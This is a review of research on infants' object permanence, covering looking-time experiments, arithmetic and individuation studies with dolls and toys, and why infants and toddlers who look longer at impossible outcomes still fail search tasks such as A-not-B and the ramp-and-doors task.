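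Aguiar and Baillargeon's 2002 experiments led them to believe that, from about 3.5 months, infants can think of the second object without a hint. The 3-month-olds looked longer at the low-window event than at the high-window event, but the 3.5-month-olds looked equally at both, as 2.5-month-olds had. Aguiar and Baillargeon propose that the youngest infants saw nothing wrong, the 3-month-olds noticed the problem, and the oldest noticed it and solved it by assuming there were two mice.

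The researchers thus interpret equal looking as ignorance at one age and as understanding at another. They recognised that this interpretation needed more support, and the paper reports eight experiments in all. They also had to account for why infants of the same age did not explain away the missing carrot. *Developments in young infants' reasoning about occluded objects* suggests that when only the top of a carrot fails to show in a high window, the infant can suppose that the carrot passed behind the screen and be puzzled about its top. When a whole mouse fails to show in a low window, the infant has to conclude that no mouse went past. This explanation is plausible and fits a preliminary study in which 5.5-month-olds looked equally at low-window and high-window events with a toy rabbit, but the researchers offered it to reconcile results they already had.

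Spelke and Kestenbaum had tested this more directly in 1986. They habituated 4-month-olds to a cylinder that disappeared behind one screen and emerged from behind a second without appearing in the gap between them. They then removed the screens and showed either one cylinder travelling the whole way or two cylinders that each covered part of it. Infants looked longer at the single cylinder, as would be expected if they had already concluded that there were two. In a later experiment, this preference was larger than in infants who saw only the test events. Aguiar and Baillargeon point out that infants may have thought of two cylinders only when they saw two, and then used them to make sense of the earlier event. Even so, they would have had to connect what they saw with the hidden part of an event that was over.

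### A path with something in the way

Other experiments hide an obstacle in the moving object's path. A toy car rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side. The experimenter then lifts the screen, places an obstacle either on the track or behind the track, lowers the screen and rolls the car again. The car comes out as usual in both cases. This is impossible when the obstacle is on the track, but the infant can tell only by remembering where the obstacle was. *Location memory in healthy preterm and full term infants* (Wilcox, Nadel and Rosser, 1996) reports that infants of both sexes looked longer at the impossible event by 6 months in a 1986 experiment by Baillargeon, but that only girls did so at 4 months in her 1991 experiment with DeVos. An effect found only in girls is less convincing than one found in the whole group, though it could mean that the ability is just emerging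 at 4 months.

The earliest evidence comes from a similar experiment that Spelke, Breinlinger, Macomber and Jacobson published in 1992. Hespos and vanMarle (2012), in *Physics for infants*, describe its design:

1. The infant sees a stage with a wall at the right-hand end. A screen comes down and hides that end.
2. The experimenter rolls a ball behind the screen. The screen goes up and shows the ball resting against the wall. This repeats until the infant habituates.
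3. The experimenter adds a second wall, nearer to the infant's left, which blocks the ball's path. The screen comes down again and leaves the top of the new wall visible.
4. The ball rolls as before. When the screen goes up, the ball is either against the new wall, which is possible, or against the old one, which is not.

Infants of about 2.5 months looked longer when the ball was against the wall where they had seen it on every earlier trial. Novelty therefore cannot explain the result, but the infants may have looked longer because the position was familiar, which is also an objection to the rotating screen experiment.

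Spelke and others then tested older infants in *Early knowledge of object motion* (1994). Infants of 6 and 10 months expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path. Infants of 4 and 6 months did not seem to expect it to keep moving smoothly in the same direction, and at 8 and 10 months this expectation was still weaker than the expectation of continuity. The researchers took the difference as evidence that continuity is part of infants' core knowledge and that they add other principles later.

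### A failure to find the effect

In *Eye tracking provides no evidence that young infants understand path obstruction*, Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with the ball and the wall, using an eye tracker to measure where the infants looked. They reasoned that an infant who knows the ball cannot have passed through the wall should look longer at the ball itself, not just at the stage. They tested 4-month-olds, partly because eye tracking is unreliable in younger infants.

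In the first experiment, 19 infants saw up to six trials with the ball at the end wall and then six test trials. They looked at the impossible outcome for an average of 6.95 seconds and at the possible outcome for 5.48 seconds, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.32). They looked at the ball itself for 3.35 seconds when it was in the impossible place and 2.9 seconds when it was in the possible place, also not a reliable difference.

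These figures weaken the earlier claim less than they appear to. The infants looked 27% longer at the impossible outcome, close to the average of about 25% in the meta-analysis by Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues. Bremner and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the average effect in that meta-analysis was smaller. Their first experiment therefore shows only that the effect is too small to appear reliably in a group of 19, not that infants lack the expectation.

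The second experiment is stronger evidence against the claim. The researchers habituated 28 infants fully, rolled either one ball or two, and then revealed two balls at once, one in the possible place and one in the impossible place. Infants looked longer at the ball in the possible place, whether they had seen one ball roll or two (p < 0.001 for both groups together). Bremner and colleagues conclude that the infants were responding to novelty, since no ball had rested in the possible place before.

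In this design, novelty and impossibility should lead infants to look longer at different events, so the result shows that novelty had the stronger influence, though impossibility may still have had some effect. But the same was true of the 1992 design, and there impossibility appeared to be stronger. The procedures differed in a few ways, such as a screen that tilted instead of sliding up and down, but no theory of what infants know predicts that this should matter. Cohen and his colleagues had also reported failures to replicate infants' apparent understanding of solidity in two conference papers, from 1995 and 1996. The evidence that very young infants expect a hidden wall to stop a ball is therefore weaker than summaries of the field usually suggest.

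Bremner and colleagues also consider whether the infants failed because the ball was hidden for too long. In earlier work, 4-month-olds perceived an object's path as continuous only if it was completely hidden for no more than about 0.4 seconds. In this experiment the ball was out of sight for 2 seconds and would have reached the wall after about 0.8 seconds. However, infants might not need to follow the hidden movement if they could see where the ball started, where the wall stood and where the ball ended up. Bremner and colleagues reply that recognising the end position as impossible still involves representing the path in some way. They also suggest that infants may sometimes sense that something is wrong without knowing what, in which case they would look longer at the scene as a whole but not at the misplaced ball.

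Another recent study found no effect even at 10 months. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020) measured pupil size, which increases with surprise and mental effort. In their videos, an animated toy either stopped in a doorway or moved past it and off the screen. The door then closed and reopened. An empty doorway was unexpected if the toy had stopped there. The pupils of 18-month-olds widened more at this outcome than at an expected empty doorway, but those of 10-month-olds did not. The researchers suggest that young infants do not automatically keep track of every hidden object, and may do so only when the object matters to them. Since the study used a different measure and videos instead of real objects, it does not directly contradict the experiments with younger infants. But it makes it risky to say that infants "have" object permanence by a certain age without saying how they were tested.

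### Containers, covers and tubes

Infants' responses at 3.5 months do not reflect a general understanding that a short thing cannot hide a tall one, because at 4.5 months they still do not apply this to a tall thing placed inside a short one. In 2001, Hespos and Baillargeon showed 4.5-month-olds a tall object with a knob on top. An experimenter lowered it either behind a short container or into the same container, until only the knob was visible above the rim. Both outcomes are impossible and look almost the same. Infants looked longer at the impossible event when the object went behind the container, but not when it went inside. They did not react to the impossible event inside the container until about 7.5 months.

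The gap is even wider for covers. *Infants' Physical World* (Baillargeon, 2004) describes experiments with Wang and Paterson in which the cover was the container turned upside down. Nine-month-olds looked longer when a tall object disappeared completely inside the short container, but not when the same object disappeared completely under the short cover. Infants reacted to the cover at about 12 months, and to a short tube, open at both ends, at about 14 months. Similarly, infants expect to see an object through a clear screen at about 7.5 months, but through the wall of a clear container only at about 10 months.

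A general improvement in memory or attention does not easily explain these delays, because the matched events hide the same object for a similar time. A 4.5-month-old who can remember the object's height behind the container should be able to remember it inside. The delays also do not mean that young infants think objects cease to exist inside containers. At 2.5 months, infants look longer when an experimenter lowers an object into a container, slides the container aside and reveals the object still standing in the original spot. At 2.5 to 3 months, they react to a comparable event with a toy duck and a cover.

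### How Baillargeon explains the delays

Baillargeon's account has to explain why infants notice some violations of continuity and solidity so early and others so late. It separates general principles, which she thinks are probably innate, from the information to which infants apply them:

- When infants watch an event, they build a representation of it, which they use to predict what will happen.
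- They apply continuity and solidity to everything in this representation, but to nothing outside it.
- At first the representation contains only the basic arrangement, such as an object going into a container. It does not include how tall or wide either of them is.
- Infants sort events into categories, such as occlusion, containment and covering. In each category they learn separately which further facts, or variables, affect the outcome, and from then on they include those facts.

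Luo and Baillargeon's *When the ordinary seems unexpected* (2005) describes the incremental-knowledge account, in which infants add variables such as height one at a time and their predictions gradually become more accurate. On this account, a 5-month-old who watches a tall object vanish into a short container may firmly believe that solid objects cannot pass through each other. But the infant has not registered the heights, so nothing in the infant's representation of the event conflicts with that belief.

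This explanation risks being circular, because any failure could be attributed to a variable the infant has not yet learned. Two further experiments reduce that risk. The explanation predicts that infants who have not learned that height matters for covers should miss a change in height when a cover hides it. Wang and Baillargeon placed a tall cover either in front of a short object or over it, then removed the cover to reveal an object as tall as the cover. Infants of 12 months noticed the change in both cases, but 11-month-olds noticed it only when the cover had been in front of the object.

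The other experiment tried to teach 9.5-month-old infants the variable early. They saw three pairs of events in which an experimenter stood a tall or a short cover next to a tall object and then lowered the cover over it. Only the tall cover hid the object completely. Afterwards, the infants looked longer when a new short cover completely hid a new tall object, which infants normally don't do until more than two months later. The lesson still worked after a 24-hour delay.

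Infants learned nothing if the object became fully hidden every time, or if they could not compare its height with the cover's. They also learned nothing if the experimenters showed them that the covers had false bottoms and were all equally shallow. Those infants saw the same link between tall covers and hidden objects, but a cover's height no longer explained why the object was hidden. Baillargeon concludes that infants learn a variable when they can explain why it matters, not merely when they notice a regularity. The false bottoms may also have distracted infants, so their failure to learn is weaker evidence than the other infants' success.

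### Explanations that assume less

In *Perception of Object Persistence*, Bremner, Slater and Johnson question whether infants reason from innate knowledge at all, and argue that object permanence develops from perception. Young infants perceive an object as continuing behind a screen when the conditions are easy, for instance when the gap is narrow and the time out of sight is short, and they manage harder conditions as they get older. This account explains well the limits on how long 4-month-olds can follow a hidden path. It explains less well why infants' expectations differ between objects hidden behind something and objects hidden inside it, since the time out of sight and the visible surroundings are much the same in both cases.

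*Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect "core" mechanics* suggests an explanation that fits that difference better, which is that infants watching containment attend to whatever decides whether the objects will touch or fit. Whether an object will go into a container depends on its width, not its height. This would explain why 4-month-olds in the 2004 experiments by Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner noticed that a wide object could not fit into a narrow container, months before infants notice a problem with height. Adults have a similar bias. In one experiment, adults watched several rectangles move in and out of view. They were worse at noticing changes in height than in width when the rectangles seemed to enter containers, but equally good at both when the rectangles went behind something.

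Adults know that a short container cannot hide a tall object, so their lapses are failures of attention. Inattention could also explain some of the delay in infants. This is compatible with most of Baillargeon's account, which also says that infants fail because they do not register the height. The disagreement is over whether they have yet to learn that height matters or their visual system gives it low priority in that kind of event. The teaching experiment favours learning, at least for covers. Attention to fit alone also does not explain why infants take months longer with covers than with containers.

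### What infants expect at each age

The ages below are the youngest at which researchers have reported each effect, and most come from a few experiments in Baillargeon's laboratory. Each effect is an average across a group of infants, and the age at which it appears can change with the display or the measure.

| Age in months | Impossible event | What infants seem to expect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
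| 2.5 | A mouse passes from one screen to another without crossing the gap | An object is visible when it is not behind anything | Aguiar and Baillargeon, 1999 |
| 2.5 | A ball comes to rest beyond a wall that blocked its path | A solid wall stops a ball (not found at 4 months by Bremner and colleagues) | Spelke and colleagues, 1992 |
| 3 | A mouse fails to appear in a low window | An object shows through an opening at floor level | Aguiar and Baillargeon, 2002 |
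| 3.5 | A tall carrot fails to appear in a high window | A tall object shows above a low screen | Baillargeon and DeVos, 1991 |
| 4 (girls), 6 (both sexes) | A car rolls past an obstacle on its track | A hidden obstacle stops a car | Baillargeon and DeVos, 1991; Baillargeon, 1986 |
| 7.5 | A tall object disappears into a short container | A tall object sticks out of a short container | Hespos and Baillargeon, 2001 |
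| 7.5 (screen), 10 (container) | An object is invisible behind or inside something transparent | Clear material does not hide an object | Luo and Baillargeon, 2004 |
| 12 | A short cover completely hides a tall object | A short cover leaves part of a tall object visible | Wang, Baillargeon and Paterson, 2005 |
| 14 | A tall object disappears into a short tube | A tall object sticks out of a short tube | Wang, Baillargeon and Paterson, 2005 |

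## Objects that come back changed in number, shape or colour

An infant who expects a hidden object to persist may still remember little about it. To find out how much infants remember, researchers add or remove an object while the screen is up, or replace one with another of a different shape, colour or kind. Infants respond to a wrong number of objects at about 5 months, but to a wrong colour only towards the end of the first year.

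### Wynn's dolls

The best-known of these experiments is in Wynn's (1992) *Addition and subtraction by human infants*. She tested 32 infants with an average age of just over 5 months. Half saw one doll on a small stage. A screen rose to hide it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen and left empty. The screen then dropped to reveal either two dolls or, if the experimenter had secretly removed one through a trapdoor, only one. The other infants started with two dolls, saw the hand take one away, and then saw either one doll or two. Each infant watched six times, with correct and incorrect outcomes alternating.

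Wynn repeated the experiment with 16 more infants. Across both experiments, infants who had seen a doll added looked at one doll for 13.0 seconds and at two for 11.9. Infants who had seen a doll removed looked at one for 9.6 seconds and at two for 12.7. A general liking for two dolls would have affected both groups alike, so Wynn compared the groups' preferences, which differed reliably (p < 0.005). The result for addition was weak on its own, since infants in that group looked only 0.6 seconds longer at the incorrect outcome in the first experiment.

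In a third experiment, 16 infants saw one doll added to another and then saw either two or three dolls. They looked at three dolls for 11.9 seconds and at two for 10.0 seconds, though they had shown no preference for three beforehand. Wynn concluded that infants work out the exact result of the addition and that humans are born able to do simple arithmetic.

Wynn kept 64 infants across the three experiments and excluded 36. Sixteen of those were fussy or drowsy, and 19 had looked much longer at one of the two numbers before the test. She reports the same pattern with those 19 included.

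### Replications and a failure

Several laboratories have replicated the effect. In *The role of perceptual and cognitive processes in addition–subtraction studies* (Slater, Bremner and colleagues, 2010), 26 of 32 infants looked longer at the impossible outcome, for an average of 10.9 seconds against 7.8 for the possible one. The result was even clearer in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks* (Bremner, Slater and colleagues, 2017), where 31 of 34 infants did so, for 17.8 seconds against 10.4.

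Wakeley, Rivera and Langer (2000) did not find this effect when they tested three groups, 68 infants in all, with computer displays. No group looked reliably longer at the incorrect number. Wynn (2000) answered in *Findings of Addition and Subtraction in Infants Are Robust and Consistent* that the evidence was much more consistent than they had suggested. They replied in *Not Proved* (Wakeley, Rivera and Langer, 2000), proposing that infants begin to calculate imprecisely with very small numbers late in infancy, and that precise calculation develops in early childhood. Other results were mixed. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, reproduced the effect with Wynn's method of analysis, but a fuller analysis showed that the boys had not behaved as Wynn would have predicted.

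Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, pooled 26 samples with 550 infants. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations in looking time (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.48), close to the expectation effect in the broader meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues. It was 0.39 with real objects on a stage and 0.22 on computer screens, where it was not reliably above zero. This difference was not significant, so it is unclear whether the displays Wakeley and her colleagues used contributed to their failure. People who move dolls by hand also know which outcome is coming and might influence the infant.

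Tests for publication bias gave conflicting results. One correction lowered the effect to 0.24 and another to about zero. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) notes that Wynn's first two results were only just significant, which is a warning sign in a field that tends to publish positive results. But selective publication does not easily explain a result of 31 infants out of 34, and that experiment came too late to be included in the meta-analysis. The effect is probably real, at least with dolls on a stage, but its size is uncertain.

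### Counting dolls or keeping track of them

The incorrect number in Wynn's first two experiments was always the number of objects the infants had seen before the screen came up. Cohen and Marks proposed in 2002 that infants simply preferred this familiar display and also liked to look at more objects. In the commentary *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, Carey (2002) suggested testing this by running the experiment with and without the addition or subtraction and keeping everything else the same.

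Slater and colleagues later did nearly that. They showed 32 infants one or two toys for as long as in their replication, then raised the screen and had an empty hand reach behind it and come out empty. The infants looked at the new number for 9.6 seconds and the familiar number for 7.7, so a preference for the familiar does not explain the effect with this timing. But what infants have seen beforehand can still change the result. Clearfield and Westfahl (2006) gave infants eight trials with one doll before the addition test, and those infants then looked longer at two dolls, the correct but less familiar outcome.

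Even if infants keep track of the hidden dolls, they may not represent the number two. They could instead keep a separate mental record of each doll, which psychologists call an object file, and match these records one by one with what they see when the screen is removed. Uller, Carey and colleagues (1999), in *What Representations Might Underlie Infant Numerical Knowledge?*, found that 8-month-olds succeeded if they saw the first object on the stage before the screen hid it, but not if the screen was already up and both objects went behind it one after the other. The sum is the same in both cases, so infants who were adding numbers should have managed both, whereas infants who were tracking objects would find it easier to start with one in view.

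Carey also describes experiments in which infants of 7 or 8 months succeeded with solid objects but failed with piles of sand that looked identical to the objects when at rest. Familiarity can't easily explain the difference, because it was the same for both. The results suggest that infants keep track of things that hold together.

Eye-tracking data from Bremner and colleagues support the same interpretation. When two dolls remained after the hand had taken one away, 15 of 17 infants looked longer at the doll that should have gone. When two dolls was the correct outcome, only 10 of 17 looked longer at the doll in that position. We might expect an infant surprised by the number to look more at both dolls, though such an infant could also single out the extra one. A third possibility is that infants respond to the total amount of stuff. Science News' *Numbers in Mind* describes a variation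 by Feigenson, Carey and Spelke in which infants reacted to total area and not to number.

Both the number account and the object-file account require infants to keep the hidden dolls in mind, so the choice between them matters less for object permanence than for the origins of arithmetic.

### One object or two

*Do infants understand simple arithmetic* (Simon, Hespos and Rochat, 1995) repeated Wynn's experiment with Elmo and Ernie dolls. In some trials, an Ernie had replaced an Elmo by the time the screen dropped. The 5-month-olds reacted to an impossible number of dolls whether or not a doll had been switched.

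The infants in Wynn's experiment could tell how many dolls there were from where the dolls stood and how they moved. Often this information is missing. If a duck goes behind a screen and a ball comes out, only the difference in their appearance indicates that there are two objects. Individuation is psychologists' term for working out how many distinct objects are present.

In 1996, Xu and Carey tested whether infants of 10 and 12 months use differences in appearance to tell that two objects are behind a screen. One object, such as a ball, came out from the left of a wide screen and went back, and then another, such as a bottle, came out from the right and went back. After several repetitions, the experimenter removed the screen to reveal either both objects or only one. Infants generally prefer to look at two objects. The 10-month-olds kept this preference, as if seeing only one object did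 not surprise them, while the 12-month-olds looked about equally at both outcomes. Xu and Carey inferred that surprise at the missing object had cancelled the older infants' preference. The 10-month-olds also lost the preference if they had first seen both objects side by side. Xu and Carey concluded that infants begin to use appearance to individuate objects between 10 and 12 months, and speculated that younger infants lack concepts such as "ball" and "duck".

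Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, thought the task was too hard because, once the screen is gone, an infant has to recall the earlier event and compare it with the new scene. They first confirmed the age difference with this kind of task. Infants saw a ball go behind a screen and a box come out, and then the screen dropped to reveal only a ball. The 11.5-month-olds looked at this for 17.5 seconds, compared with 9.9 seconds for infants who had seen a ball on both sides. The 9.5-month-olds did not look longer after seeing the ball and box.

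They then left the screen up and changed its width. The ball and the box measured 22 cm together, and the narrow screen measured 21 cm, so it could not hide both at once. Control infants saw a smaller ball and box that fitted behind either screen. The average looking times, in seconds, were:

| Age | Large objects, narrow screen | Large objects, wide screen | Small objects, narrow screen | Small objects, wide screen |
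|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 months | 31.2 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 19.1 |
| 7.5 months | 28.5 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 19.2 |

The infants looked longer only when the ball and the box could not both fit behind the screen, so they seem to have concluded that there were two objects. If they had only noticed a ball turning into a box, they should have looked longer in all four conditions. Each group had only six or seven infants, but the same pattern appeared at both ages. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) extended the result to 4.5-month-olds. Part of the disagreement with Xu and Carey is therefore about the test, because infants can use appearance to tell two objects apart well before they can use it to predict what they will see when the screen is removed.

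### Shape before colour

A ball and a box differ in several ways at once. Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, changed one feature at a time and found that infants begin to use them at different ages:

- shape and size at 4.5 months
- pattern at 7.5 months
- colour at 11.5 months

Woods and Wilcox (2006), in *Infants' ability to use luminance information to individuate objects*, describe this as a division between features of an object's three-dimensional form, which infants use first, and features of its surface. Infants start to use luminance, or how light or dark a surface is, at 11.5 months as well. Woods and Wilcox (2010), in *Covariation of color and luminance facilitate object individuation in infancy*, report that infants do better when colour and luminance change together.

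Infants can tell colours apart long before 11.5 months, so Wilcox suggests that the order reflects what they attend to when they reason about hidden objects. The exact ages depend on the task. When the experimenter removes the screen, even 12-month-olds have failed to infer that there were two objects from combined differences in colour, size and pattern, though they succeeded when the shapes belonged to different kinds of thing.

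### Remembering the kind of thing but not its features

An infant may use a feature to decide that there are two objects and then forget which object had it. Kibbe and Leslie found this in earlier experiments with 6-month-olds, in which they hid two objects one after the other in separate places. The infants did not notice if the first object had changed shape, but they were surprised if it had vanished.

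Kibbe and Leslie (2019), in *Conceptually Rich, Perceptually Sparse Object Representations*, asked whether infants of this age might still remember what kind of object was hidden. The experimenter put a ball behind one screen and a doll's head behind another, then lifted the screen in front of the object she had hidden first. Half the infants saw the original object, and half saw a substitute. Each row below comes from a separate experiment with 24 infants. Looking times are in seconds, averaged across trials that revealed a ball and trials that revealed a head.

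| Change behind the screen | Original object | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and upright head swapped | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Ball and upside-down head swapped | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| A different ball or a different upright head | 8.6 | 7.0 |

Infants looked reliably longer at the substitute only in the first experiment. Turning the head upside down does not change its colours or parts, but makes it harder for infants to see as a face. In the last experiment, the substitute was the same kind of object but looked very different. For example, a green ball with red dots replaced a yellow and red striped one. Kibbe and Leslie concluded that the infants had remembered what kind of object was hidden but forgotten its features.

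The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is good. The first experiment gave only weak support, but in a replication with 30 new infants, those who saw an upright head and a ball swapped looked much longer than those who saw the same swap with the head upside down (about 11.1 seconds versus 6.2). The second half depends on finding no difference between groups of 12, and a comparison that small could easily miss a small effect. The experiments also only contrasted something human with something non-human. Infants might have remembered that there was a face behind the screen, which doesn't require a concept of a person, and this ability may not extend to cups and shoes.

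Infants can remember a hidden object without remembering what it looked like. Some machine benchmarks based on infant trials include changes of number and shape. If a benchmark also included colour and weighted all three equally, it would not match the infant results, because infants in Wilcox's experiments began to respond to changes of colour about seven months later than to changes of shape. A model that noticed a missing object but not a change from red to green would lose marks for behaving like a 6-month-old. A model that noticed the colour change but not the missing object could get the same total, even though it missed the change that directly tests object permanence. Equal weights would be reasonable in a test of whether a model expects what adults expect, since adults also expect a hidden ball to keep its colour. A comparison with infants needs a separate score for each kind of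 change.

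## Why infants who look longer still fail to search

Looking times suggest that infants of about 3 months expect a hidden object to stay where it was, but infants don't search for hidden objects by hand until about 8 months, as Piaget reported. The gap reappears in two-year-olds, who can easily find a toy under a cloth but fail some search tasks that seem to need only what young infants already know. Keen pointed out in *Representation of Objects and Events* (2003) that this mismatch casts doubt on how researchers interpret both kinds of result. Search tasks may conceal what children know, or looking tests may exaggerate it. Knowledge may also come in degrees, with searching requiring more of it than looking does.

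### The A-not-B error

An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After repeating this several times, the experimenter hides the toy at place B, which is just as easy to reach, while the infant watches. Infants between about 8 and 12 months often search at A again, which is called the A-not-B error. An infant who thought the toy had ceased to exist would have no reason to search anywhere, so the error suggests confusion about where the toy is, not about whether it exists. Piaget thought the infant still connected the toy with the action that had uncovered it before.

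Changes unrelated to knowledge of objects can remove the error. Smith and Thelen found that 10-month-olds were more likely to search correctly if they sat for the A trials and stood for the B trial. Infants also do better when they can reach immediately. In 1988 Baillargeon and Graber reported that 8-month-olds remembered the right location in a version of the task that required only looking.

Munakata used a neural network to show how a child could remember that the toy is at B and still reach for A. The network had two kinds of memory. Each trial at A left a latent trace, a lasting change in the network's connections that made A the more likely choice next time. An active trace held the toy's current location, but only as long as the network could keep the relevant units active. While the active trace was weak, the latent trace outweighed it and the network selected A. As the network became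 better at sustaining activity, it began to select B.

### The ramp and the doors

Toddlers make a different mistake in a task that Berthier and colleagues introduced in 2000. Keen and Shutts (2007), in *Object and event representation in toddlers*, describe how it works:

1. A ramp runs behind a screen that has four doors in it.
2. The experimenter places a wall across the ramp next to one of the doors. The top of the wall, painted a different colour, sticks out several centimetres above the screen.
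3. The experimenter lets go of a ball at the top of the ramp. It rolls out of sight and stops at the wall.
4. The child opens a door to get the ball.

Before the test, the children watch the ball stop at the wall with no screen in the way, and they practise opening the doors. They search eagerly and stop once they have the ball, so they think there is a ball to find. Yet none of the 2-year-olds in the original experiment chose the right door more often than chance, and only 3 of the 16 children aged 2.5 did. Most children solve the task at about age 3.

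In *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) used a simpler task with only two hiding places. Three times, children saw a ball drop behind a screen and land on the floor of a stage. The experimenter then added a shelf, put one cup on it and another underneath, and dropped the ball again. Only 12 of 30 two-year-olds (40%) reached for the upper cup, compared with 14 of 15 children aged about 2.5 (93%). The younger children did not just prefer the lower cup, since 83% of another group chose the upper one when they had to guess which cup held a ball without seeing it fall. When the shelf had been there from the start, 80% chose correctly.

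The 2-year-olds seem to have searched where they had last seen the ball land. This resembles the A-not-B error, except that they had only watched the earlier trials, without reaching. But the earlier drops cannot be the whole explanation, because Hood and colleagues left them out in another experiment and 2-year-olds still chose correctly only 45% of the time. These children had just played a guessing game with the same apparatus, which may have encouraged them to keep guessing.

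Keen and her colleagues then varied the ramp task to find out what 2-year-olds found difficult. With four doors, guessing gives 25%.

| Version of the task | Result at 2 years |
|---|---|
| The ball rolls behind a solid screen | No child above chance |
| The child sees the ball stop before the screen comes down | 2 of 18 children above chance |
| The screen is clear and only the doors are opaque | 39% correct, and 36% in a later study |
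| A pompom attached to a toy car shows through a window in the door | Nearly all correct |
| The wall shows through a window in the door | Chance |
| The child places a doll on the open ramp to catch the ball | 49% correct (chance unknown, but low) |
| The child places the doll through a door in the screen | 32% correct, not reliably above chance |

The children in the second row did not have to work out that the wall would stop the ball, because they had seen it happen, yet most still chose the wrong door. Other measures suggest that children did not use the wall as a marker. Eye tracking showed that 2-year-olds looked at it on only 20% of trials, and they chose correctly on just 25% of those. Wrapping the wall in flashing red lights barely helped.

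Keen and Shutts conclude that 2-year-olds have trouble imagining how the ramp, wall, ball and door fit together when they cannot see them all. This explains why children did better when they could see the whole ramp. It also explains why the pompom helped when the wall did not, since the pompom was part of the object the children were looking for. If this is right, a child can fail to find an object while knowing that it still exists and that a wall would stop it. A 6-month-old's failure to search is therefore poor evidence that the infant lacks object permanence.

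### Is the action too difficult?

Bower proposed that younger infants fail to search because they cannot yet remove a cover to reach a toy. Diamond later linked this difficulty to a part of the frontal cortex that matures between 5 and 8 months. Baillargeon argued that infants have trouble planning the actions, not carrying them out. In a 1990 experiment, she and her colleagues found that 5.5-month-olds looked longer when an experimenter retrieved a hidden toy with an action that could not have worked. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) argue more generally that tasks requiring action never test physical knowledge alone.

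If infants fail to search because the action is difficult, they should have as much trouble with a transparent cover as with an opaque one. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) tested this in *The Effects of Graded Occlusion on Manual Search and Visual Attention* with 36 infants between about 5 and 8 months old. An experimenter put a toy on a platform, hung a small cloth curtain in front of it and moved it within reach. Infants retrieved the toy on 53% of trials when the curtain was transparent, 24% when it was semitransparent and 14% when it was opaque. They first looked away after about 6 seconds with the transparent curtain and after about 2 seconds with the others. Shinskey had noticed that 10-month-olds almost never look away from a hidden toy until they are holding it.

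The researchers thought the results were consistent with a lack of object permanence but recognised that the comparison was imperfect. Infants often grasped the toy through the transparent curtain, so they did not have to move the curtain. They may also have found it harder to aim at a toy they could not see. A visible toy keeps attracting attention, which could make an infant more eager to get it.

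Shinskey and colleagues also included a trial with an opaque curtain and no toy. Infants reached less often on this trial (1.08 times on average, against 1.58 with a hidden toy), as they would if they knew that nothing was there. But this trial always came last, when the infants may have been tired or bored.

Two other experiments better control for the difficulty of the action. Munakata and her colleagues taught 7-month-olds to bring a distant toy within reach by pulling a cloth or pressing a button. The infants did this less when a screen hid the toy, though the action was the same. Shinskey later cut a slit in a curtain so that infants could reach through it. Six-month-olds still searched less for a hidden toy than for a visible one, while 10-month-olds searched about equally for both.

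Infants do better when a toy is hidden by darkness than by a screen. From about 5 months, they reach for a toy after the lights go out, which suggests that they retain something about an object they can no longer see. Supporters of the motor explanation point out that in the dark, infants have nothing to move aside. But a visible screen might also interfere with the infant's memory of the toy in a way that darkness does not. And in one experiment, 8-month-olds were as likely to reach in the dark when no toy had been hidden as when one had, so reaching in the dark is not always a search for an object. Motor difficulty probably accounts for only part of the delay.

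### A memory too weak for reaching

Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, proposed that infants' memory of the hidden object is strong enough to affect looking but too weak to produce a reach. They built a neural network to show how this could happen.

The network received a simplified view of a stage, one moment at a time. In some sequences, a screen moved across the stage, hiding a stationary ball and then revealing it again. In others, there was no ball. At each moment the network predicted what it would receive next, and its connections changed to reduce the error. It received no signal that the ball was still behind the screen. While the screen covered the ball's place, the view was the same with or without a ball, so the network could predict the ball's return only if its internal units kept some trace of the ball. The trace was weak at first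 and grew stronger with training.

The researchers measured the network's sensitivity to the hidden ball by comparing how strongly it predicted a ball when there had been one and when there had not. This sensitivity corresponds to infants' looking time. They then added an output for reaching that used the same internal units, and held back its learning because infants master reaching later than looking. At an intermediate stage, the network's weak trace of the hidden ball changed its prediction but did not make it reach, although it did reach for a visible ball. A video model may likewise store information about a hidden object that its output does not use.

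The network shows that a single memory growing gradually stronger could produce both the early success in looking and the later success in reaching, but it does not show that infants work this way. The researchers built in part of the result by delaying the reaching output, but that delay alone would not explain why reaching for hidden balls lagged behind reaching for visible ones.

Shinskey and Munakata later tested a prediction of this account in *Familiarity Breeds Searching*. If experience strengthens an infant's memory of an object, infants should search more for a familiar hidden object than for a new one, although they usually prefer new things. The researchers let 24 seven-month-olds reach for one clay object until they lost interest, then presented that object or a new one, either in the light or just before switching the light off. With the lights on, infants reached for new objects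 on 88% of trials and for the familiar one on 39%. In the dark the preference reversed, and they reached for new objects on 20% of trials and for the familiar one on 32%.

This supports the account well because the researchers predicted a reversal that a general preference for either kind of object cannot explain. But infants might instead believe that all hidden objects persist and forget new ones more easily. Holding a new object in mind might also take so much effort that little is left for planning the reach. Shinskey and Munakata discuss both possibilities but argue that supporters of innate principles can keep adding such limits to explain away each failure.

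A stronger memory may also not help with the ramp task. Hood and colleagues suggest that 2-year-olds remember that the ball is behind the screen but never work out where the wall stopped it. If so, they have no memory of the ball's final location to strengthen.

### Recognising a wrong outcome without predicting the right one

A looking test may require less of a child than a search task does, because the child sees how the event ends and only has to notice that the ending does not fit what came before. To search, the child must predict the ending.

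In 2003 Hood, Cole-Davies and Dias gave the same children, aged 2.5 and 3 years, a looking test and a search test. In the looking test, the experimenter opened the doors on either side of the wall. Children of both ages looked longer when the ball was on the far side, as if it had rolled through the wall. When they had to find the ball themselves, the 2.5-year-olds failed. However, the ball had always rolled from the same direction, so its impossible position was also new.

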